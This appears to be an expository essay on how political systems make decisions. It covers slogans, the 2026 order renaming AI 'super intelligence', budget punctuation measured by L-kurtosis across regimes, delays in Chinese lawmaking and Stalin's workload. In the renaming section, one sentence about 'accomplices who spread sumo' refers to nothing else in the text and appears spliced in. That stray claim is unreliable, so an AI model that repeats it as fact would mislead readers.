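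Such ceremonies hide public opinion from the ruler too, since a frightened crowd looks the same as a loyal one. On 21 December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu held a rally in Bucharest to show that he had public support. Part of the crowd began to jeer on live television, so viewers across the country learned at once that others opposed him. He fled the capital the next day.

When people associate a policy's slogan with a leader, the policy becomes harder to change. Anyone who criticises the policy also seems to criticise the leader, so subordinates keep their doubts to themselves. And because everyone has repeated the slogan, everyone will notice when it disappears, so it is difficult to correct the policy quietly. In February 1977, five months after Mao's death, an editorial committed the party to uphold whatever policies he had decided and follow whatever instructions he had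 given. Deng Xiaoping's allies wanted to drop some of those policies, and in May 1978 they published a rival slogan, that practice is the sole test of truth. To avoid attacking Mao directly, they defended it with his own slogan, "seek truth from facts". The party leadership endorsed their position in December 1978, 22 months after the editorial.

"Zero-COVID", a slogan that Chinese state media linked closely to Xi Jinping, created a similar difficulty. Elected leaders have this problem too. George H. W. Bush promised "no new taxes" in 1988, agreed to raise taxes in 1990 and lost the next election, but his replacement had never made the promise. Vague phrases are easier to keep when policy changes. The Chinese party has used "socialism with Chinese characteristics" for very different economic policies since 1982.

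### Renaming artificial intelligence

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He argued that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports. He also dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A week later he signed an executive order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

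Federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. According to the order's full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. But the definition quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* shows that the new term covers exactly the systems an existing statute calls artificial intelligence, so ordinary prediction software now counts as super intelligence even though it is no more capable than before.

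The order had almost no legal effect. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order changes no statute, places no duty on private companies and contains no penalty. Agencies do not have to change existing regulations or contracts. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can adopt one.

The new wording did create a good deal of office work. The Navy applied it at once and gave commands 30 days to check their public material, according to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* (2026). DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (2026) reports that the State Department extended it to emails, speeches and official titles. UA.News' *NASA replaces AI with superintelligence under Trump order* (2026) describes four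 stages of changes at NASA between 9 October and 23 December. One new web address could break connections between programs.

NASA staff could not even write "formerly known as AI", according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. Some of them warned that replacing "AI" with "superintelligence" would confuse people, because the new term already meant a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) points out that a government document that never mentions artificial intelligence may still be about it, under the new name. State laws and industry standards still use the old term, and Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) lists this mismatch among the order's possible complications.

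The name spread slowly outside the government. Trump wrote on 8 October that the White House considered anyone who used the old term to be "THE ENEMY", which would make it awkward for his officials to drop the new one. On 28 November, after a Fox News host kept saying "artificial", he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* judged that the term had "failed to find acceptance". A binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Beijing kept its own name for the technology in its new talks with Washington. The accomplices who spread "sumo" made up 37% of their groups, whereas federal civilian employees are under 1% of Americans, although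 federal websites reach many more people.

Edelman's theory fits this case fairly well. Hindustan Times describes the new name as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. The order changed the name but added no guardrails. The president signed it only a week after the speech, because he could change his agencies' vocabulary without asking Congress.

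### When a shared cue saves time

Symbols can also make large groups faster, since people who recognise the same cue can act together without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information desk at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

Sweden used a shared cue to switch its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. Campaigners put the letter H, for *höger* ("right"), on signs, milk cartons and underwear, and at 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967 drivers across the country changed sides. A detailed document would probably not have coordinated them so precisely. But the decision and preparations had taken years. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters rejected the change. Parliament approved it only in 1963, and the authorities then spent four years preparing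 roads, vehicles and drivers.

The cue saved time at the last step of the decision chain, when people already knew what to do and wanted to do the same as everyone else. It could not have helped the Swedes decide whether to switch. A slogan saves less time when it gives people something to support but no instructions, because officials still have to work out or argue over what it means.

A familiar cue can hinder the response to a new danger. During the wildfire that destroyed Lahaina, Hawaii, in August 2023, officials did not sound the island's warning sirens. The head of Maui's emergency agency said afterwards that residents had learned to treat the sirens as a tsunami warning and run to higher ground, so some might have run towards the fire. Critics replied that the state's guidance listed wildfires among the sirens' uses.

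## Public budgets under elected and unelected governments

Punctuated equilibrium theory uses the attention bottleneck to explain punctuated change, in which policy stays stable for long periods and then shifts suddenly. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory in 1993 from case studies of American policy on issues such as nuclear energy and pesticides.

Researchers look for this pattern in budgets because governments usually adopt one every year and express nearly all their activities in the same unit, money. Researchers can therefore compare changes in school spending with changes in defence spending, which would be hard to do with the texts of laws.

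Suppose the need for flood defences rises by 7.2% a year, doubling over ten years. Two governments each raise their spending from 100 million to 200 million over the same period. The first adds 7.2% every year. The second adds 1% every year except the eighth, when a flood prompts it to add 83%.

| Year | Smooth budget (millions) | Sudden budget (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 132 | 104 |
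| 7 | 162 | 107 |
| 8 | 174 | 196 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 |

By year seven the second government spends 55 million less than it needs to, and a year later it spends 22 million too much. Anyone who compared only the first and last budgets would see no difference between the two.

### How L-kurtosis measures jumps

A single spending line gives too few changes to study, so researchers pool the yearly changes of many lines and plot how often each size of change occurs. If each change were the sum of many small, independent influences, the plot would roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The plot for real budgets has a taller peak in the middle, because most lines hardly change, and longer tails, because a few change enormously. Moderate changes are scarcer than in a normal distribution.

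L-kurtosis expresses this shape as a number. For every possible set of four changes, the calculation subtracts three times the gap between the middle two from the gap between the highest and lowest. It then averages the results and divides by twice the average gap between two changes. A normal distribution scores 0.123. Higher scores, up to a limit of 1, mean more stasis and more large jumps.

An older measure, ordinary kurtosis, gives a normal distribution a score of 3. It raises each change's distance from the average to the fourth power, so a change ten times as far away counts 10,000 times as much. A few unusual budget lines can therefore determine the score.

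### Friction in American institutions

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, tested whether policy moves in bigger jumps where agreement is harder to reach, using 15 US datasets totaling 305,486 observations. Their opening example is Social Security, the public pension system. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged reform in the 1940s, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone, but Congress made only two very minor adjustments between 1939 and 1950. The 1950 law then raised benefits by 77%. Inflation-adjusted spending, which had grown 3% the year before, grew 25% and 37% in the next two years.

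Ordinary kurtosis averaged 6 for elections, the stock market and newspaper coverage, where people need little or no formal agreement to act. It averaged 23 for congressional hearings, specialist reporting on Congress, executive orders and laws, and 72 for budgets. Executive orders scored 10, compared with 24 for laws. The efficiency hypothesis predicts this gap, because a president can sign an executive order without Congress.

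The gap is weaker evidence than it first appears. When Jones and colleagues fitted curves to the data instead of relying on kurtosis, executive orders fell between laws and hearings. Hearings also had higher kurtosis than laws, although a committee can schedule a hearing far more easily than Congress can pass a law. Fads and bandwagons can produce the same long tails as institutional friction, and the study could not separate the two. It also covered only one country, which has a free press, so it could not show what happens when leaders face fewer obstacles but hear less bad news.

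### Four countries that changed regime

Baumgartner and colleagues made that comparison within countries whose political systems had changed, which holds much of each country's culture and many of its problems constant. They collected Russian budgets from 1998 to 2014, Turkish budgets from 1970 to 2004 and Brazilian budgets from 1964 to 2010. They sorted the years using ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties and classes countries as free, partly free or not free. The main test excluded years before the ratings began.

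All these countries had gone through currency changes or severe inflation. For Russia and Turkey, the researchers therefore subtracted the growth of the whole budget from the growth of each budget line. If the whole budget grew by 7%, a line that grew by 10% counted as a 3% rise, and a line that fell by 10% counted as a 17% cut. For Brazil, they could use an accepted inflation adjustment. They excluded changes caused by redefining a spending category.

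| Country and rating | Years | Changes measured | L-kurtosis | Ordinary kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, partly free | 1998–2003 | 435 | 0.446 | 74 |
| Russia, not free | 2004–06, 2010–14 | 526 | 0.515 | 98 |
| Turkey, partly free | 1970–72, 1979–2004 | 746 | 0.706 | 457 |
| Turkey, free | 1973–78 | 161 | 0.657 | 95 |
| Brazil, partly free | 1972–85, 1995–2001 | 979 | 0.354 | 87 |
| Brazil, free | 2002–10 | 575 | 0.321 | 231 |

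L-kurtosis was lower in the freer period in all three countries. In Malta, it also fell over a much longer time, from 0.652 under direct British rule (from 1827) to 0.569 after the Maltese gained self-government in the 1920s and 0.483 in the independent democracy of 2001–2011. If political freedom made no difference, and L-kurtosis were equally likely to be higher or lower in each country's freer period, all four results would fit the information hypothesis by chance one time in 16.

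The differences between free and unfree years within each country are small, however. Russia's is the largest of the three in the table at 0.069, while Turkey and Brazil in their free years differ by 0.336, almost five times as much. Budgets jumped more in Turkey's free years than in Russia's unfree years. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that something other than the political system explains most of the variation between countries.

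Ordinary kurtosis gives the opposite result for Brazil, where it was more than twice as high in the free period. L-kurtosis is the safer measure because a few extreme budget lines affect it less, but the theory is also meant to explain extreme changes. In Malta, the score for the recent decade depended heavily on tiny budget lines, where a small sum makes a huge percentage change, so the researchers excluded lines below one million euros.

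The ratings also don't match the division between elected and unelected governments. Brazil's partly free years include both military rule until 1985 and 1995–2001, when it had an elected president. Elected governments ran Turkey for most of its partly free years. The main test therefore compares degrees of freedom, and none of its three countries has both a free and an unfree period. Baumgartner and colleagues partly answer this objection by repeating the analysis with other democracy ratings and with the historical dates of regime changes, and the results were similar. Removing years of economic turmoil from the Brazilian and Turkish data didn't change the results much either.

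Missing records are harder to deal with. The Russian series has no figures for 2007–2009, and authoritarian governments can withhold or alter what they publish. The researchers suspect that rulers are more likely to hide large, unpopular shifts than small ones, which would mean the true scores under authoritarian rule are even higher. They have no evidence for this, and a government could also invent changes that never happened.

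### Hong Kong and the Chinese provinces

Hong Kong offers a larger contrast within one place. Lam and Chan (2015), in *How Authoritarianism Intensifies Punctuated Equilibrium*, argued that officials who don't face voters can ignore pressure for longer but then respond more forcefully when it threatens the regime. Hong Kong held its first legislative elections, which were indirect, in 1985. L-kurtosis fell from 0.713 for 1946–1985 to 0.49 for 1985–2007, though voters could not remove the government even then.

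In *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*, Chan and Zhao (2016) compared these figures with the budgets of 28 Chinese provinces and autonomous regions from 1995 to 2012. They calculated how much each policy area's share of regional spending changed from year to year. The average L-kurtosis was 0.87, far above that of national budgets in the democracies they used for comparison, which ranged from 0.37 in the United Kingdom to 0.54 in the United States. It was 0.402 for American states together and 0.363 for Danish local governments.

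The British and American figures support the case for centralised power, since a British government with a parliamentary majority faces fewer vetoes than an American president. The Chinese figures go against this pattern. One plausible explanation is that vetoes make budgets jump more when leaders are about equally well informed, but that cutting off bad news can outweigh the advantage of fewer vetoes. This explanation can't be complete, because Hong Kong after 1985 scored lower than the United States without being a democracy.

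Chan and Zhao also tested whether Chinese officials adjust budgets more steadily when they get clearer warnings. They ranked regions by labour disputes per person, because Chinese leaders watch industrial unrest closely as a threat to the regime. Regions with more disputes tended to have steadier budgets. The rank correlation was −0.276, meaning that in about 64% of pairs of regions, the one with more disputes had the lower L-kurtosis. The relationship was statistically significant but weak, and it may also reflect other differences between regions, such as how industrial they are. Guangdong, a major manufacturing province, had one of the lowest L-kurtosis scores, at 0.659.

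Chinese regional governments also spent money outside their official budgets. Chan and Zhao think this matters little because most of the money went to infrastructure and state-owned companies. But if a province moved a project into or out of its official budget, its spending could appear to jump even though the total hadn't changed.

Elected local governments can have very uneven budgets too. In *Measure Thrice, Punctuate Once*, Workman and Thomas (2024) report from their earlier research that county and town budgets in Appalachia, a mountainous and often poor part of the eastern United States, jump about as much as those of authoritarian regimes. McDowell County, West Virginia, for example, usually has too little money to change anything until a federal or state grant arrives. Spending on a problem can then jump even if officials have known about it for years. The steadiness of a government's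 income may therefore explain part of what researchers attribute to political systems.

### Hungary and governments in between

Hungary has had several political systems, so researchers can compare more than two. In *Punctuated equilibrium in democracy and autocracy*, Sebők and Berki (2018) analysed 2,580 spending observations from 1868 to 2013. Their results supported the information hypothesis, but the largest punctuations came in partly free periods rather than unfree ones. If better information always made budgets steadier, the unfree periods should have had the largest punctuations.

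Sebők, Balázs and Molnár (2022), in *Punctuated equilibrium and progressive friction in socialist autocracy, democracy and hybrid regimes*, looked for the same anomaly in other records. They compared communist rule and the years leading up to it (1945–1990), democracy (1990–2010) and Viktor Orbán's governments of 2010–2018, which they classed as a hybrid of democracy and authoritarian rule. Besides budgets, they used 5,963 laws and decrees and 6,547 interpellations (formal questions that ministers must answer in parliament). Attention to different subjects shifted more sharply under non-democratic rule than under democracy. Results for the Orbán years depended on the type of record and did not consistently fall between the two. Scores for hybrid rule were especially high only in the later stages of policymaking.

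Sebők and colleagues suggest why parliamentary questions might follow a different pattern under such a government. Orbán's supporters in parliament increasingly used interpellations to praise decisions or repeat campaign messages, so a sudden change of subject could reflect a new campaign rather than a newly discovered problem. The study's budget data also end in 2013, three years after Orbán returned to power.

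The study can't show how quickly any of these governments reacted. Members of parliament asked so few questions in the communist era (18 in 1973 and one in 1975) that the researchers had to combine the data into electoral terms of about four or five years. A government that took three years to act on a problem could therefore look the same as one that took three weeks.

### The dispute over the measure

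Some researchers doubt that L-kurtosis suits the theory. In *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, Kaplaner and Steinebach prefer the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Applied to budgets, it measures how unequally change is spread over time. The smooth flood budget would score 0, because every year has the same increase, and the sudden one would score about 0.8. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues argued in 2019 that L-kurtosis understates stasis, and proposed fitting a t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails can be made thicker or thinner.

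Workman and Thomas compared the three measures using 18,834 spending changes in West Virginia's 55 counties between 2012 and 2023. L-kurtosis and the Gini coefficient largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.85, and switching between them moved a typical county only three or four places in the ranking. Switching to the t-distribution moved it 14 or 15 places. Their data were hard to fit with a t-distribution, so the disagreement doesn't prove L-kurtosis wrong. But differences as small as those in Russia, Turkey and Brazil might not hold under a different method.

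*Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019) raises a deeper problem with all three measures. Researchers usually infer delay from the shape of budget changes without measuring the underlying needs, which may change little in some years and sharply in others. Suppose yearly changes in need follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2% in nine years out of ten and 30% in the tenth. Even if a government met every need immediately, its budget changes would have an ordinary kurtosis of about 28, higher than the figure for American laws. If authoritarian periods contain more wars or economic crises, their budgets could jump more for this reason alone.

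The scores also leave out timing, because L-kurtosis ignores the order of the changes. If the second government had made its 83% increase in year two instead of year eight, it would have acted six years sooner but received the same score. *Policy agendas and regime liberalisation*, a thesis on Hong Kong, measures speed more directly, by how fast bills moved through the legislature between 1975 and 2016. It argues that new political parties both intensify bargaining and increase the exchange of information. A budget score reflects only the combined effect of the two, so we can't use it to determine whether an authoritarian government that learned of a problem as early as a democracy would act on it sooner.

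## How long China takes to pass a law

Budget scores do not measure timing, but records of a law show the year officials first planned it and the dates of its readings and final vote. China is a useful test of the efficiency hypothesis because one party controls every body involved in lawmaking, and the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), does not vote down bills that the party leadership has approved. If concentrated power makes agreement quick, most Chinese laws should pass when the leadership plans them to.

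### From plan to vote

The full NPC has almost 3,000 members and normally meets once a year, so its Standing Committee, which meets about every two months, handles most laws. In the first year of each five-year term, the committee publishes a legislative plan. Category I lists bills that should pass within the term, Category II lists bills that need more work, and Category III lists subjects that officials still have to study. The 2018 plan had 116 numbered projects, 69 of them in Category I, according to NPC Observer's *Analysis of 13th NPCSC Legislative Plan Pt. 2* (2020).

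A ministry usually writes the first draft. The State Council, China's cabinet, was responsible for 70 of the 116 projects. Ministries have the staff and expertise, but they can also use a draft to gain power. For example, the Ministry of Finance deleted a clause in the Budget Law that let the central bank manage the national treasury. Experts and legislators objected, and a later version restored the clause.

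Other ministries, provinces and state-owned companies then comment on the draft, and the State Council's legal officials try to reconcile their demands. Once the State Council and senior party leaders approve the bill, it goes to the Standing Committee, which normally reads it at three separate sessions. Two readings are enough if the parties concerned broadly agree, and one is enough for a narrow change or, since March 2023, an emergency.

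The legislature itself is fairly quick. NPC Observer's *Term Review* (2023) timed the 110 bills that passed between 2018 and 2023. The 51 bills with three readings took 9.8 months on average from first reading to passage, and the 36 with two readings took 4.6 months. The longest wait usually came after the first reading, because an unwritten rule requires officials to settle nearly every dispute before the second. The slowest bill was a revision of the Securities Law, which took 56 months after the stock market crashed in 2015, soon after the bill's first reading.

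### Laws that miss the plan

These figures exclude drafting and bargaining between ministries. The political scientist Rory Truex studied the whole process in *Authoritarian Gridlock?* (2018) and found that 48% of laws did not pass within the period set in the legislative plan and about 12% took more than ten years, according to the abstract on NPC Observer. Since few bills spend even two years in the legislature, a law that takes ten years must spend most of that time with officials.

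The 12% is better evidence of slowness than the 48%, because a missed deadline may mean only that the plan was too optimistic. Some of the longest delays concern the state's own institutions. After 1979, the law on the organisation of the courts had no major update until a revision passed in October 2018, although four earlier plans, beginning with the one for 1993–98, had listed the revision as a Category I project.

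Some Chinese laws are delayed for reasons other than disagreement. Statutes usually codify what officials have already tested, as NPC Observer points out, so leaders may hold back a law while they are still changing the policy. Truex also stresses that division within the ruling coalition (the officials and organisations whose support the leadership relies on) slows a law down, and that a sudden rise in public attention can get it moving.

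### Fragmented authoritarianism

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg explained in *Policy Making in China* (1988) why a one-party state has such divisions. A Chinese ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other orders. They have to bargain or take the dispute to a shared superior, who has many others to settle. This system became known as fragmented authoritarianism.

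One case was the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze. Areas upstream would lose land to the reservoir, while provinces downstream wanted protection from floods. Officials argued about the dam from the 1950s until the National People's Congress approved it in 1992.

Li (2021), in *The Durability of China's Lawmaking Process under Xi Jinping*, calls such ministries and provinces de facto veto players. They have no legal right to block a bill, but they can object for so long that its sponsors give up. Similar conflicts occur under more personalist rule. Williamson and Magaloni (2020), in *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes*, describe a Russian bill on tax crimes that the government rejected. President Putin sent it to parliament himself, and officials delayed and amended it there before it became law. They also argue that even the most personalist autocrat has too many decisions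 to make alone and must delegate some.

### The Food Safety Law

In 2004, Chinese media reported that fake infant formula had killed at least a dozen babies in Anhui province. The State Council began revising the 1995 Food Hygiene Law that year. Five agencies each regulated a different stage of the food supply, such as farming, processing or restaurants. Truex found "infighting and territorial behavior" among government bodies. A bill for a new Food Safety Law did not reach the Standing Committee until December 2007.

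By the second reading, in late August 2008, the dairy company Sanlu knew that its infant formula contained melamine, an industrial chemical that makes diluted milk pass protein tests. Sanlu had told the city government of Shijiazhuang on 2 August, six days before the Beijing Olympics opened. City officials did not tell the province until 9 September, 38 days later, which is the kind of delay the information hypothesis predicts. The public learned the company's name on 11 September. An estimated 300,000 people fell ill, most of them small children.

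Legislators revised the bill heavily after the scandal, gave it a third reading in October and passed it on 28 February 2009. Truex and Li both use the case to show how public anger can push a law through. The dates support this only weakly. A third reading two months after the second is normal, and the bill spent 14 months in the legislature, longer than the average for three-reading bills a decade later. It might have taken even longer without the scandal, but there is no way to check.

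The scandal may have affected the law's content more than its speed. Yang and colleagues compared 133 bills with the laws passed between 2008 and 2023 by counting the fewest edits needed to turn one text into the other. Legislators changed bills more when the party leadership or the public was paying attention, and less when responsibility was split among many agencies. Yang and colleagues conclude that competing agencies had left the draft of the Food Safety Law ambiguous, and that public concern made those agencies less able to protect their own interests.

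Counting edits doesn't measure their importance, since changing one word can move a power from one agency to another. But the study suggests that the leaders often haven't fully agreed on a bill when it reaches the legislature.

### The two Foreign Investment Laws

In January 2015 the Ministry of Commerce published a draft Foreign Investment Law with 170 articles. The draft would have required most foreign investors to report their investments instead of applying for approval, so many agencies would have lost the power to grant licences, along with the fees and influence that came with it. Li studied the 62 comments on the ministry's website, 29% of which came from local government bodies. The finance department of Jiangsu province wanted to replace "audit" with "finance" in one article so that finance departments, not auditors, would inspect foreign companies' accounts. A city commerce bureau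 wanted cities to have powers that the draft gave to provinces.

The draft went no further. An official involved told Li that the agencies' disagreements made consensus almost impossible. This evidence is limited because Li couldn't see what the ministries wrote to one another.

A new bill had its first reading in December 2018, and the NPC passed it on 15 March 2019 by 2,929 votes to eight, with eight abstentions. Li attributes the speed more to the trade war with the United States than to Xi Jinping's greater power after the NPC removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018. The new law banned officials from forcing foreign companies to hand over technology, a major American complaint that the 2015 draft had not addressed.

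The bill was also much less ambitious, with 42 articles. It left out most of the disputed parts, including the chapters on national security review and inspections, so few agencies still had a reason to object. Because the trade war and the cuts came together, we can't tell from this case which mattered more. The cuts also postponed some of the disagreement, since officials still had to decide how to apply the law's vague promises to investors.

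### When the leaders already agree

Some Chinese laws pass quickly. The Hong Kong National Security Law of 2020 went through two readings in 12 days. In May 2021 the party leadership decided to let couples have three children, and the Standing Committee changed the law that August after a single reading.

| Law | First official step | First reading | Passed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food Safety Law | July 2004: revision begins | December 2007 | February 2009 | 4 years 7 months |
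| Foreign Investment Law | January 2015: first public draft | December 2018 | March 2019 | 4 years 2 months |
| Hong Kong National Security Law | May 2020: NPC orders the law | June 2020 | June 2020 | 1 month |
| Three-child amendment | May 2021: party decision | August 2021 | August 2021 | under 3 months |

In the two fast cases, the top leaders had settled the main question before the measured period began, so the speed supports the efficiency hypothesis only for the steps after agreement. The measured times leave out how long the leaders took to decide, which in the case of births was many years. A group of Chinese demographers asked the government in 2004 to relax the one-child limit, but it kept the limit for most city couples until 2013 and ended the policy only at the start of 2016.

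### Rules for artificial intelligence

China regulated chatbots within months. Its internet regulator published draft rules for AI that generates text, images and other material on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The regulator and six other agencies issued the final rules without a vote in the NPC, and they took effect on 15 August. The final rules were milder than the draft and exempted systems that companies did not offer to the public.

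A comprehensive AI law has taken much longer. The State Council said in its 2023 and 2024 plans that it was preparing to submit a draft. China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the Standing Committee was promising only "further research" on AI legislation. In May, the State Council promised to speed up the work but left an AI law out of the 14 drafts it planned to submit that year, according to National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). A planning official repeated the promise on 3 November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no national law specifically on AI, more than two years after the European Union adopted its AI Act.

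Chinese leaders may prefer to wait, since agencies can change their own rules more easily than the legislature can change a law while the technology is developing. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 also added some provisions on AI (Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026)). Provinces and cities are passing AI rules, and 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes this local legislation as scouting the way for later national rules. The missing AI law is therefore weak evidence of deadlock, but it shows that a stated plan to legislate can go unfulfilled for three years.

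### Party documents and regulations

The time China takes to pass a law may be a poor measure of how quickly it makes decisions, as the AI rules suggest. Chinese leaders often make their real decisions in party documents, and the State Council and ministries can issue regulations without the NPC. For example, China has had five-year plans since 1953 but did not pass a law on how to make them until March 2026. NPC Observer (2026) describes that law as codifying the party's authority over planning.

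Regulations can take effect much sooner than laws. In July 2024 a Beijing newspaper reported that tanker trucks were carrying fuel and then cooking oil without being cleaned. A compulsory hygiene standard for transporting cooking oil took effect seven months after the report. An amendment to the Food Safety Law with stricter rules for such transport had its first reading in June 2025, according to Xinhua's *China mulls amendments to Food Safety Law* (2025), and took effect that December, 17 months after the report. The government also eased some rules on foreign investment in 2016 and 2017, while the larger reform was stalled. Truex's figures therefore overstate how long the government takes to act on a problem.

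But bargaining can continue after a party document calls for a law. In November 2013 the party's Central Committee called for faster work on a national property tax law. The tax would have given local governments a steadier income, but it risked lowering house prices and would have taxed many officials who owned several homes. The Standing Committee put the law in Category I in 2018, but it had not passed when the term ended in 2023.

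### Building quickly after a decision

China is also known for building quickly. It opened its first 350 km/h railway line in 2008 and had more than 40,000 km of high-speed railway by the end of 2022. Workers began building the Three Gorges Dam in 1994 and finished the main wall in 2006. Few democracies could move more than a million people out of a reservoir's path in that time, partly because residents could sue or vote against the project.

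Only the last step, construction, was this fast. Decades of argument came before the 12 years of building, so the dam looks slow when the whole response is counted. Local officials must also want the result. A researcher interviewed in Asterisk's *China's Policy Failures* explains that growth targets suit local governments because growth brings them revenue, while food safety, aviation safety and environmental protection cost them money. So fast construction is a poor guide to how quickly the same officials will enforce a safety rule.

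### A comparison with the United States

Average passage times are hard to compare across countries. In the United States, bills that have not passed expire when each two-year Congress ends, and their supporters must introduce new ones. No American bill could therefore take 56 months to pass, as the Securities Law did, even if Congress had debated the same proposal for decades. A fair comparison would follow each subject from the first official proposal and include proposals that never became law.

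One pair of food safety laws allows a rough comparison between China and the United States. Contaminated spinach caused a large outbreak of *E. coli* in the United States in September 2006, and salmonella in peanut products killed nine people in 2008 and 2009. Senators introduced a food safety bill in March 2009, and President Obama signed the Food Safety Modernization Act in January 2011. The American law spent 22 months in the legislature, compared with 14 for the Chinese one. Counted from the spinach outbreak, it took four years and four months. The Chinese law took almost five years from the deaths in Anhui, although its drafters faced no opposition party or election.

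## Decision-making at the top of the Soviet Union

Chinese ministries can stall a law for years because they have to bargain with one another, but Joseph Stalin could overrule any ministry. His government is therefore a good test of what happens when nobody can block the ruler. The Soviet archives opened in the 1990s, and *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005) surveys what historians found there. From about 1932 until his death in 1953, Stalin had his way on every matter. He ended the Great Terror, the mass arrests and executions of 1937 and 1938, with a single memorandum.

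### Stalin's workload

The Politburo was the Communist Party's highest committee and had about ten full members. Its meeting on 5 March 1932 had 69 people present and 171 items on the agenda. The members didn't try to debate them all. Wheatcroft (2004) explains in *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny* that every item arrived with a draft resolution. The members usually accepted it, postponed it, dropped it or sent it to a small commission for redrafting.

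Stalin soon did without most of these meetings. Rees, in *Leaders and Their Institutions*, counts 47 in 1932 and two in 1939. Yet Wheatcroft counts more items settled in the Politburo's name, up from 3,705 in 1932 to 3,945 in 1934, or about 11 a day. Officials settled nearly nine in ten of the 1934 items by polling members individually, and members rarely objected. Rees thinks this partly streamlined a process that had often been slow, as the efficiency hypothesis predicts for the agreement step.

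Stalin did much of the remaining work himself. Gregory and Harrison, citing the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, report that he spent 1,700 hours in official meetings in 1934, or more than 200 eight-hour days. Wheatcroft's records of visitors to Stalin's Kremlin office show only 501 hours for that year. Stalin also held meetings elsewhere, but he attended only 14 Politburo sessions in 1934, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. If he had spent all 501 hours on the Politburo's business, each item would have received less than eight minutes.

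### Why small decisions went to the top

Many of these items were trivial. *The Wheels of A Command Economy* (2001) describes how the top party leaders personally allocated most newly built vehicles to large users. In early 1933 the Politburo rejected a distribution plan that its own transport committee had approved, and tripled the number of vehicles for Kazakhstan.

Stalin did not want to make so many decisions. In September 1933 he wrote to his colleagues that he would not read their drafts on education: "The paperwork you are throwing at me is piling up to my chest." He told them to decide for themselves. A few weeks later he scolded them for not following his proposed distribution of tractors exactly.

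Stalin's colleagues had good reason to keep asking him for decisions. Anyone higher up could reverse a subordinate's decision, and a subordinate who decided nothing could not be blamed if something went wrong. Gregory and Harrison call the result the "dictator's curse". It made the attention bottleneck worse, since a file waits much longer once the official handling it is nearly always busy.

Stalin did escape some of this work. Davies, in *Making Economic Policy*, quotes him approving a wage reform in 1931 "on trust" without reading it, and says Stalin left most industrial questions to the minister for heavy industry, Sergo Ordzhonikidze. In 1951 Stalin received visitors for only 94 hours, but officials still issued 3,214 decisions in the Politburo's name. The number of decisions is therefore a poor guide to how many Stalin personally considered.

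### Plans that were never final

The Soviet economy was supposed to run on plans, but a factory typically received a few output targets midway through the period they covered. Its managers worked out the cost and productivity targets afterwards, for the reports. Nearly every plan in the ministries' archives is labeled "draft" or "preliminary". Historians who searched for final annual plans had found only one by 2005, for light industry in 1939.

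The investment plan for 1936 shows why. On 19 July 1935 the head of Gosplan, the state planning commission, proposed a budget that he put at 19 billion roubles. Two days later Stalin suggested 22 billion. Ministries and regions asked for more, and the government issued a decree for 27 billion before 2 August. Agreement had taken less than two weeks, far less than most legislatures need for a budget. But nobody could hold Stalin to a decision he had made alone. Ministries kept asking for more, he kept giving way, and the final figure was 35 billion.

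This freedom let Stalin move money and materials quickly to whatever mattered most, but it constantly disrupted managers' work. "It is better to have one plan than to change it twenty times," the minister for the aviation industry complained in 1946. Ministries protected themselves by submitting proposals at the last minute and hiding what their factories could produce, so planners knew less than they would have under stable rules.

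To get around this problem, Stalin relied on Gosplan to tell him the truth, since its officials did not have to meet production targets and so had less reason to lie about them. The political police also gathered economic information for him.

Bad news about the harvest did reach Stalin. In October 1931 party secretaries from the Volga told a meeting of the party leadership that drought had made their grain quotas impossible, and the Politburo cut several regions' quotas by a total of two million tonnes. It cut Ukraine's quota three times in 1932. These concessions came quickly but were too small, because the leaders feared that sending more grain to the villages would starve the towns and wreck their industrial programme. Early in 1933 the Politburo refused further aid, then made 35 decisions to release small amounts of food between February and July. Millions died in the famine. The leaders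 had heard the warnings but did not have to face voters, so a lack of pressure to act explains this failure better than a shortage of information.

### The cost of secrecy

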